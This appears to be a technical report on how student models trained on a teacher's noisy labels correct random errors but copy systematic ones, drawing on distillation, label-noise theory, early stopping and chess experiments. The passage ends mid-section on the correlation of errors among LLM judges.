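# Random and systematic teacher errors: when student models correct them and when they copy them

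## Teachers, students and two kinds of wrong label

In machine learning, a *teacher* is a model, person or group whose outputs serve as training labels for another model, the *student*. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called *distillation*. Engineers do it mostly for cost and speed. For example, a large language model may label text well but be too expensive to run on millions of documents, so it labels a sample and a smaller model learns from that. The teacher is sometimes wrong, and the student usually has no correct answers to compare with. Some students still become more accurate than their labels, while others reproduce nearly all the mistakes. The usual explanation for the improvement is that the teacher's errors average out, which depends largely on the kind of error.

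### Labels written by a model

A phone company might want to use 1,000 messages from its support chat to learn to spot customers who are about to leave. A large model, the teacher, labels each message "leaving" or "staying". A small model, the student, trains on the labeled messages and then classifies later ones. The teacher's labels are *pseudo-labels*, meaning that a model produced them and nobody has confirmed that they are correct. A *clean label* is one known to be correct.

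*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) took a similar approach to 14 classification tasks from published social science. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled 1,000 texts per task, and small BERT-type models, with around 110 million parameters, learned from the labels. This saves money, since labelling one earlier study's 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 alone would have cost nearly $9,000. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 judge each text three times on 24 emotional dimensions, then trained four compact models on the combined answers.

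A *hard label* is the teacher's single best answer. A *soft label* is its full set of probabilities. In an example from Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, the hard label for a picture is "cat", while the soft label gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, which also tells the student that this cat looks rather like a fox. The classical training objective adds two penalties for each input *x* with observed label *y*:

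−log *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*) + λ Σₖ *p*ₜ(*k* | *x*) log [*p*ₜ(*k* | *x*) / *p*ₛ(*k* | *x*)]

*p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The left-hand term rewards agreement with the observed label, the right-hand term rewards agreement with the teacher, and λ sets the balance between them. When the company has only pseudo-labels, the objective doesn't use the true labels.

### Label noise

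Statisticians describe wrong labels by a probability: how likely each label is, given the true label and the input. In the notation of *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021),

*T*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = P(given label is *j* | true label is *i*, input is *x*).

*Uniform* noise, also called symmetric noise, doesn't depend on the input or its class. With *K* classes and an error rate ε, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets each wrong label with probability ε/(*K* − 1). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) connects this case with labellers who assign labels at random.

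Under *class-dependent* noise the odds depend on the true class and on nothing else about the input. Two classes need only a small table, called a transition matrix. For the phone company it might be:

| True label | Teacher marks "leaving" | Teacher marks "staying" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Staying | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This teacher misses 30% of the customers who intend to leave and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Both error rates are the same whether the message is furious or polite.

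*Input-dependent* noise drops that restriction, so *T* can change from one message to the next. Language models make errors of this kind. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, sort academic publications by field. It correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers that belonged under "Database". When they grouped those papers into clusters with similar content, its accuracy was 81.0% in one cluster and 21.6% in another. A transition matrix would have assigned 64.7% accuracy to both. A survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), noted that most methods of the time assumed noise independent of the input, largely because input-dependent noise is hard to model. Input-dependent noise is more realistic, as *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also holds, so results proved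 for uniform noise need some care when the labeller is a model.

### Errors that look alike and are not

A *random error* is a wrong label that can't be predicted from the input. For example, a teacher that samples its answers from its own probabilities may happen to label one plain cancellation "staying". A *systematic error* depends on the input, so the same kind of input gets the same wrong label again. The message "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means a lost customer for Swisscom and a new one for Salt. In the data used in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026), 36 of the 231 distinct messages change label with the company in this way. A teacher that labels every "switch" as leaving will consistently mislabel Salt's new customers as losses.

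The distinction between random and systematic errors has long been used in measurement. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) applies it to labels from language models in much the same sense as this report. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "systematic" for errors that come from ambiguity in the task itself and "random" for errors that come from the particular model. An error that one model makes consistently is therefore random under that definition but systematic in this report.

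A *predictable error* is a systematic error that a given student can work out from its input, so the same error may be predictable for one student and not for another. Suppose the teacher misreads Swiss German and labels every message in dialect as "staying". A student that reads the original messages can recognise the dialect and learn to make the same error, but a student that receives only English translations mostly cannot tell which messages were in dialect, so the wrong labels look like random noise to it.

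A *coherent error* is a set of wrong answers that follow from one false rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) created such errors by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. In a comparison set, he replaced each name with a random name of the same type. Systematic errors are not always coherent. For example, a teacher that labels "switch" messages as leaving and dialect messages as staying makes two systematic errors, but no single rule produces both. The distinction matters because training can preserve errors that follow a false rule while reducing scattered ones.

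Finally, a *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that one model gives repeatedly to one question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent when the model's top answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing. For example, a model might give the same wrong birth year for one minor poet every time and be right about all the others. Asking the model again would never expose this mistake, but the mistake is not part of a wider pattern that a student could learn from other questions.

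Repetition also comes in degrees. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures it as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, this is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If four of six wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", *C* is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47. A self-consistent error has *C* = 1.

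### A teacher with no randomness in it

Many teachers are deterministic, meaning that the model always gives the same label to the same message. For any fixed input, the probability of a wrong label is therefore either 0 or 1. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use this point to object to theories that treat a teacher's mistakes as noise. They observe that some inputs get the wrong label without any outside process corrupting it. Taken literally, this means that such a teacher makes no random errors, so an argument about averaging them out doesn't apply.

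Whether an error is random depends on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about randomness in general, using pseudorandom number generators, which are deterministic programs. Someone who knows the secret starting value can reproduce every digit, but an observer with limited computing power who doesn't know it can't distinguish a strong generator's output from chance.

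Let φ(*x*) be the features of an input that the student actually uses. The student can't distinguish between messages with the same φ, so it can learn only P(given label | φ(*x*)), an average over all of them. If 100 messages share the same φ and the teacher mislabels 20, the student has a 20% error rate in its labels and can't predict which are wrong, even though all 100 labels were fixed in advance. "Random" therefore has to mean unpredictable to the student, and changing the student can make a random error predictable even if the labels stay the same.

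That also makes φ hard to specify. It depends on what the student receives, on its architecture and on how long it trains, because a large enough network can memorise individual examples and then treat every input differently.

### The averaging argument

With this in hand, the claim that errors average out can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Among the inputs that the student treats alike, the correct label is the most common one.
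2. The student cannot predict which of those inputs carry wrong labels.
3. The student answers with its most probable label.

If all 100 messages in the earlier example come from customers who mean to leave, a teacher that marks 80 "leaving" and 20 "staying" is 80% accurate. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the shares of each label in the group, so the student gives "leaving" a probability of about 0.8. Its most probable answer is therefore "leaving" for all 100 messages, including the 20 that the teacher marked "staying". Giving the right answer where the teacher's label was wrong is called *correction*. Here it makes the student 100% accurate, with no new information about any single message.

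Each premise can fail. Theories of noisy labels often assume that the correct label is the most common, as *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) does to guarantee that learning is possible. But suppose the teacher gets only 45 of the 100 right. Averaging favours the majority label whether or not it is correct, so the student now answers "staying" every time, and accuracy drops from 45% to zero. This could happen in the cluster of database papers where gpt-3.5-turbo was right 21.6% of the time, if the wrong labels there are concentrated in one other field. Pangakis and Wolken similarly warn that a classifier built on GPT-4's labels would magnify its biases.

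Or suppose the teacher labels 80 of the 100 messages correctly, but the 20 wrong labels are all on messages that name a competitor. A student that notices the names learns a separate rule for those messages and copies all 20 mistakes. It no longer treats those 20 messages like the other 80, so the correct label is no longer the most common one within the smaller group. It is still useful to separate the premise that the correct label is the most common from the premise that the student treats the messages alike, because the accuracy of the labels is evidence only about the first. A student trained on labels that are 80% correct could correct every mistake or none of them.

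The student can be more accurate than its labels only if it gives its most probable answer. If it drew answers at random from its probabilities, it would answer "leaving" 80% of the time and be exactly as accurate as its labels, with about the same number of errors but on different messages.

Choosing the most probable answer is not always enough to remove a teacher's errors, however. In *CHSM8* (2026), a project on chess-playing models, a small student learned from about three million sets of labels that Google's Gemma-4-31B had written about chess games. The student gave its most probable labels, which avoided sampling noise, and matched the teacher more closely than a second sample from the teacher did. Yet 4.5% of its labels contradicted the facts of the game, compared with 4.7% of the teacher's. If the teacher's errors had been mostly random, choosing the most probable labels should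 have removed many of them. Presumably they were mostly errors that the teacher typically made.

### Three standards of success

"The student beat its teacher" can mean several things. The student may be more accurate than the labels it trained on. It may be more accurate than the best single teacher, which can be a different result when several teachers contributed. If the combined labels are 85% correct and the best teacher alone is 90% correct, a student at 88% beats the labels but not the best teacher. Or the student may match one of the same design trained on clean labels, which is the natural comparison for measuring how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy.

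Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, point out that none of these standards implies another. In one of their constructed cases, the labels have an average squared error of 5 and a student trained on clean labels has an error of 2. The student trained on the faulty labels ends at 3 or 6, depending on the direction of the teachers' errors. At 3, it has improved on its labels but is still worse than the clean-label student. A student can also match one trained on clean labels while doing worse than its own labels. For example, a very small model that can reach only 80% accuracy when trained on perfect labels might also reach 80% when trained on labels that are 90% correct.

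Pangakis and Wolken's experiment shows why the choice matters. They score models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag) with recall (the share of deserving texts that got it). These are medians over the 14 tasks:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the teacher | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
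| BERT trained on human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The student matches its teacher, GPT-4, on F1 and scores slightly below the same architecture trained on human labels, which stand in for clean labels here. The other columns show that GPT-4 and its student both flagged too many items, while the model trained on human labels flagged too few. The student seems to have inherited a systematic error from GPT-4, and F1 alone would have hidden most of it.

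The chess project separates the standards in another way. Its developers retrained the student on only the 80% of label sets that contained no contradictions, and the student's rate of contradicted labels fell to 0.5%. That was better than the teacher's 4.7% but worse than the training labels, which had none. The improvement came from the filter, and averaging need not have contributed.

All of these comparisons need a test set with clean labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher for its training data but kept the teacher's labels out of the benchmark, because a score against them would measure agreement with the teacher. A student tested against those labels would lose a point for every teacher error it corrected.

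## Random errors: why the most common label wins

The first premise of the averaging argument is that the correct label is the most common one among the inputs the student treats alike. This can hold even when most of the teacher's labels are wrong. In a task with ten possible answers, the teacher can be wrong six times out of seven, as long as each wrong answer comes up less often than the right one.

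### What training pushes the student towards

Most classifiers learn by minimising *cross-entropy*. For each training example the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the label in the training set. Take a group of inputs that the student can't tell apart, and let *q*ₖ be the share of them that the teacher labelled *k*. The student has to give every member of the group the same probabilities *p*ₖ, so its average penalty is

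−Σₖ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ + Σₖ *q*ₖ log (*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

The first sum after the equals sign depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the label shares. It is never negative, because log *t* ≤ *t* − 1 for every positive *t*, and it is zero only when *p*ₖ = *q*ₖ for every label.

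The penalty is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities equal the label shares. The student's top answer is then the teacher's most common label for the group, so it is right exactly when that label is correct. The size of the lead doesn't matter. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, the student gives the 34% answer every time.

This assumes that the student can represent those probabilities and that training reaches the minimum. It also uses the actual label shares in the training set. If the set is small, a wrong label can be the most common by chance, and this causes most of the harm from random errors.

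### Two possible labels

If there are two possible labels and each label is wrong with probability η, the correct label has a share of 1 − η, so it is the most common whenever η is below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner can then find an approximately correct rule by choosing the rule from a finite list that disagrees with the fewest labels. They also showed that finding this rule can be computationally hard. When η is one half, the labels carry no information, and when η is higher, they are better evidence for the opposite rule.

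Their proof also shows how much data the noise costs. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a fraction *d* of inputs. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the bad rule looks worse by only *d*(1 − 2η). Chance variation in an average over *m* examples shrinks like 1/√*m*, which means that halving the gap quadruples the data needed. With *N* candidate rules and a tolerated failure probability δ, it is enough to have

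*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / [*d*²(1 − 2η)²].

The factor 1 − 2η is simply the correct label's lead, (1 − η) − η. Its inverse square gives the extra data that this formula asks for:

| Share of wrong labels | Lead of the correct label | Data needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

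The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand, because the lowest rate of disagreement among the candidate rules is an estimate of it.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues extended the analysis to class-dependent noise, where positive examples have error rate ρ₊ and negative examples have error rate ρ₋. Their error bound contains 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) multiplied by a term that typically shrinks like 1/√*n* with *n* examples. The number of examples needed for a given error bound therefore grows like 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)², or 1/(1 − 2η)² when both rates equal η.

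Unequal error rates cause a further problem for ambiguous inputs. The phone company's teacher missed 30% of the customers who were leaving and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If a certain kind of message comes from a leaving customer with probability *r*, the teacher marks it "leaving" with probability 0.70*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*), which exceeds one half only when *r* is above about 0.69. For messages where 60% of customers leave, the teacher's most common label is therefore "staying", and a student that has learned the labels perfectly answers "staying" even though most of these customers leave. Natarajan and colleagues showed that moving the decision threshold corrects this. Here the student should answer "leaving" whenever its probability for that label exceeds 0.375. Clear-cut messages don't need this adjustment, because the teacher labels most of them correctly in both classes.

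When the error rate varies with the input, a teacher that is right more than half the time overall can still mislead the student. Angluin and Laird gave an example with two kinds of input, both truly positive. One kind makes up 10% of the data and gets a wrong label 60% of the time. The other makes up 90% and gets a wrong label 48% of the time. The overall error rate is 49.2%, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls the rarer kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so it fits the labels better than the true rule does. More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong rule. A proof in *Label Noise* (2024) uses an extreme version, in which an input's noisy label is always 1 whatever its true class, so collecting more labels doesn't help.

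### Ten possible labels and mostly wrong ones

With more classes, random errors spread over more wrong labels, so each gets a smaller share. Suppose there are ten classes, and for every clean label the training set has 20 labels drawn uniformly at random. On average, each class gets two of those 20. The correct class therefore has 3/21 of the labels, and each of the nine wrong classes has 2/21. About 14% of the labels are right, but a student that learned these shares exactly and chose the most common label would be right every time.

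However, the student model needs enough labels for the correct one to be reliably the most common. Among 21 labels for one group, the correct label leads a given rival by one on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by about 2.2. Among 2,100 labels, the average lead is 100 and chance typically shifts it by about 22.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this on image classifiers. They kept a fixed set of clean examples and added α randomly labelled examples for each one, then measured accuracy on clean test labels. These are the results for the best networks at the highest noise levels they tried:

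| Images | Random labels per clean label | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits in 10 classes | 100 | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 10 | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 5 | 18-layer residual | 70% |

The ImageNet figure is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. In the MNIST case, the correct label made up 11/101 of the labels and each wrong one 10/101, a lead of under one percentage point. Accuracy also depended on the kind of student. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% when trained on the same MNIST labels.

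The networks needed many more examples as the noise rose. To reach 90% on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels per clean one (α = 10), and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The inverse-square rule predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5, because the correct label's lead is 1/(1 + α). For the same number of training examples, networks trained on only clean labels always did better.

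The most direct test of the premise used MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Rolnick and colleagues gradually made one false label more common than the others, until it was as common as the correct label. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common. Favouring a randomly chosen false digit lowered accuracy only slightly more than favouring one that networks often confuse with the true digit.

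They also looked at why training survives so many wrong labels. A network learns from small batches of examples, averaging over each batch the *gradient*, the direction in which to change its parameters. If the batch were infinitely large, the average loss with *K* classes would be proportional to

−log *p*(true label) − (α/*K*) Σₖ log *p*(*k*).

The left-hand term rewards the true label. The right-hand term is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. A network trained directly on this loss did not lose accuracy on MNIST as α rose. In real batches the random labels cancel only roughly, and raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made the network more robust.

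All this noise depended at most on an image's true class, never on the image itself, so the networks couldn't predict which sevens had wrong labels. The experiment therefore tests the first premise but guarantees the second, that the student can't predict the errors. Errors in labels like those gpt-3.5-turbo gave the database papers may be predictable, and people still disagree about what the MNIST result implies for human labellers.

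### Networks can memorise random labels

The derivation implies that a large student will copy every mistake if it treats each training image as its own group. Each group then has only one label, which is automatically the most common, so matching the label shares means reproducing that label even when it is wrong.

Networks can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A version of Google's Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on its training labels, but only 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and about 90% with standard measures against overfitting. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and their test error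 rose steadily with the share of random labels.

On MNIST, the networks of Rolnick and colleagues did essentially as well when the noisy examples came from images that appeared only once. Their success therefore doesn't seem to depend on the reuse of images in the original design, where the same image appeared once with the correct label and many times with random ones. That reuse could have mattered because no network can memorise an image that has conflicting labels.

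A better explanation is that networks learn what many examples have in common before they learn exceptions. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

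Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, used the gradient to explain why networks learn from correct labels before memorising wrong ones. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to *p* − *y*, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the given label. At the start of training, this gap is about the same size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction, while the contributions from random labels largely cancel. As the network learns to classify the clean examples correctly, their gaps shrink towards zero. The gaps for mislabelled examples grow because the network's predictions increasingly differ from their labels. Eventually these examples dominate the gradient, and the network memorises them. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even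 in a linear classifier separating two clusters of high-dimensional data. They also observed it in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, which at first predicted the true class for many mislabelled training images and later predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

Their remedy adds a loss term that favours agreement with a running average of the network's earlier predictions. Test accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2% at 40% noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% at 80%.

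Language models can follow the same sequence. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with random wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit of the answer for nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them and was still nearly perfect on new sums. For many of the sums it had memorised wrongly, its middle layers still computed the correct digit, which the wrong digit replaced near the output. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and earns rewards for matching the given answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) found that here too, correct answers become more frequent early in training,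 even on problems with a wrong answer key.

Networks don't always learn the pattern before the wrong labels, though. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also used arithmetic tasks, but computed each update from the whole training set. In the first stage of training, its networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the clean ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. The paper suggests that each noisy example can affect the update more than a clean one does. So learning the pattern first seems to be a common result of how people train networks, and one that can fail even when the errors are random.

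### When to stop training

If the network learns the shared pattern first, stopping training early keeps it and leaves most of the exceptions unlearned. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the inputs form tight clusters, each with one true label, and that a limited fraction of the labels in any cluster is wrong (at most a quarter for two classes labelled −1 and 1). After a certain number of steps, the network gives the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. To fit the wrong labels, its parameters would have to move much further from their starting values. In their MNIST experiment with half the labels corrupted, an early-stopped network gave the true label for close to 100% of its training images.

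More data makes a wrong label less likely to lead by chance. It also slows memorisation, because the student must store each new exception separately, while a new example of a known pattern takes hardly any extra storage. Arpit and colleagues found that enlarging the training set increased the time needed to fit it much more when part of the data was noise. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data. Limiting what the student can change may have a similar effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that language models are more robust to 20–60% label noise when engineers train only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

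Choosing the moment to stop would seem to require clean labels, but under uniform noise it doesn't. If a student's true accuracy is *A*, there are *K* classes and the labels have an error rate ε, its expected score against noisy labels is

(1 − ε)*A* + ε(1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1).

The score on held-out noisy labels rises with true accuracy *A* exactly when 1 − ε is greater than ε/(*K* − 1), that is, when the correct label is the most common one. The score then peaks at the same time as the true accuracy. With ten classes and 40% noise, students with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score about 49% and 54%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives the relation and adds a correction for noise rates that vary between inputs. The correction depends on whether the student is more accurate where the labels are worse. However, as in any test against the teacher's own labels, a student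 would score higher for copying a weak teacher's systematic errors.

Tests on simple networks suggest that stopping this way reduces accuracy only slightly. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), stopping according to 1,000 noisy validation labels lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points, even at noise rates of 60% and 80%. The loss was also at most a few points with Label Wave, which needs no validation set and instead tracks how many training predictions change from one pass through the data to the next.

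Large networks may not need to stop training early. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label, and their accuracy declined little afterwards. The same happened when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs.

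To show how this is possible, they exactly solved the simpler case of a *kernel* method, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. One part of the similarity measure captures the rule that the examples share, and another lets the method store individual exceptions. Depending on the balance between the two parts, test error either falls and then rises again, which makes early stopping necessary, or keeps falling until the method fits every label. At the boundary between these cases, fitting every label gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stage of training. It is still an open question why large networks should end up near such a balance.

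A student that fits every label still repeats the teacher's mistakes on the training examples, even if it is very accurate on new ones. A phone company that wants better labels for the 1,000 messages it already has should therefore stop training early. If it only wants to classify later messages, it might do just as well by training a large network to the end.

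## Errors that differ between teachers or between samples

Suppose five teachers label each of the phone company's messages "leaving" or "staying", and each teacher is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes. If the teachers share every error, the vote is always unanimous and the majority is right 70% of the time.

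The majority vote can also be less accurate than the individual teachers. Suppose that three of the five teachers are wrong on half the messages, with the errors spread evenly among the teachers, and that all five are right on the other half. Each teacher is right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time. If the teachers are just as accurate individually but no more than two are ever wrong about the same message, the majority is always right. When each teacher is right 70% of the time, the vote can therefore be right anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time.

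If a student trains on all five sets of labels and gives its most probable answer, as the third premise of the averaging argument requires, that answer is the teachers' majority label, so nobody has to count the votes. A student that samples its answers instead only matches the teachers' 70% accuracy.

### Why an imitator has to choose its top answer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. They use "transcendence" for the case where a model trained to imitate a group of experts scores higher than the best of them. In their setting, each training input gets its label from one of *k* experts, chosen at random with equal chances. With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, the student learns the average of the experts' probabilities,

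*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*).

Sampling an answer from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and imitating them. The student's expected score is therefore the mean of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

To do better, the student has to favour its more probable answers. Engineers usually control this with a *temperature* τ, which changes each probability *p*ₖ to

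*p*ₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ).

A temperature of 1 leaves the student's probabilities unchanged. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the larger one to about 0.84, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to more than 0.999. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the student gives its top answer, which is the experts' most common choice, approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that the student beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its top answer.

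They worked out two cases where it does. In one, a single expert gives a best answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an answer at random. This is uniform label noise again, and the top answer is always right. In the other, each expert knows one field and guesses evenly among all the answers in the other fields. With five experts and ten possible answers, the right answer gets a share of 0.28, with 0.20 from the expert who knows it and 0.08 from the four who are guessing, while each wrong answer gets 0.08. This depends on the guesses being scattered. If the four non-experts all believed the same wrong answer, it would have a share of 0.80 and the right answer would have 0.20.

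### Chess models that outplay their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion between January and October 2023. Each model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of characters listing the moves and the result, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

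At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The improvement was concentrated in a small share of positions, with gains of more than 5 points in some. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This would make sense if weak players mostly make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in different positions, so that a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

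Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failure at 1500 happened because stronger players' moves vary less. They measured variety by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 when every legal move is equally common. As they had predicted, average entropy fell as the rating cap rose. This evidence is fairly weak because it compares only three datasets and covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Entropy also falls whether players agree on the best move or on a blunder, so it can't show whether they share errors.

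*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that weak players share some blunders. It studied Maia-2, a model that predicts which move a human chess player of a given rating will make. The researchers collected more than a million positions where Maia-2's top prediction was a blunder for the lowest-rated players and the best move for higher-rated ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. If Maia-2's predictions are accurate, a vote among the lowest-rated players would choose the blunder in each of these positions. The researchers selected the positions for this property, so their number doesn't show how often they come up in play.

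### Experts who share a misconception

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by controlling the errors directly. They built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its top answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

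The simulation drew each expert's false beliefs independently, so the wrong answers to any question were scattered. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and they describe another way for a student to beat its sources in that case. People may write more about subjects they know, so experts would not be equally likely to label every input. Even a student that samples its answers can then beat the best expert. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each of them writes 90% of the text in their own field, a student that samples from what it has learned scores 90%.

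In the experiment with 5,000 fields, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy also rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. However, the false beliefs seem to have come from random substitutions. If so, the experiment didn't include a widely shared misconception. When 99 people share a false belief, one person who knows better has to write more than 99 times as much about the subject as each of them to outvote them.

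### How much language models' errors differ

Whether several language models make good joint teachers depends on how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. With *k* models, the number of independent votes that carry the same information is roughly

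*n*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p* and their correctness has an average correlation ρ, the share of correct votes has variance

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

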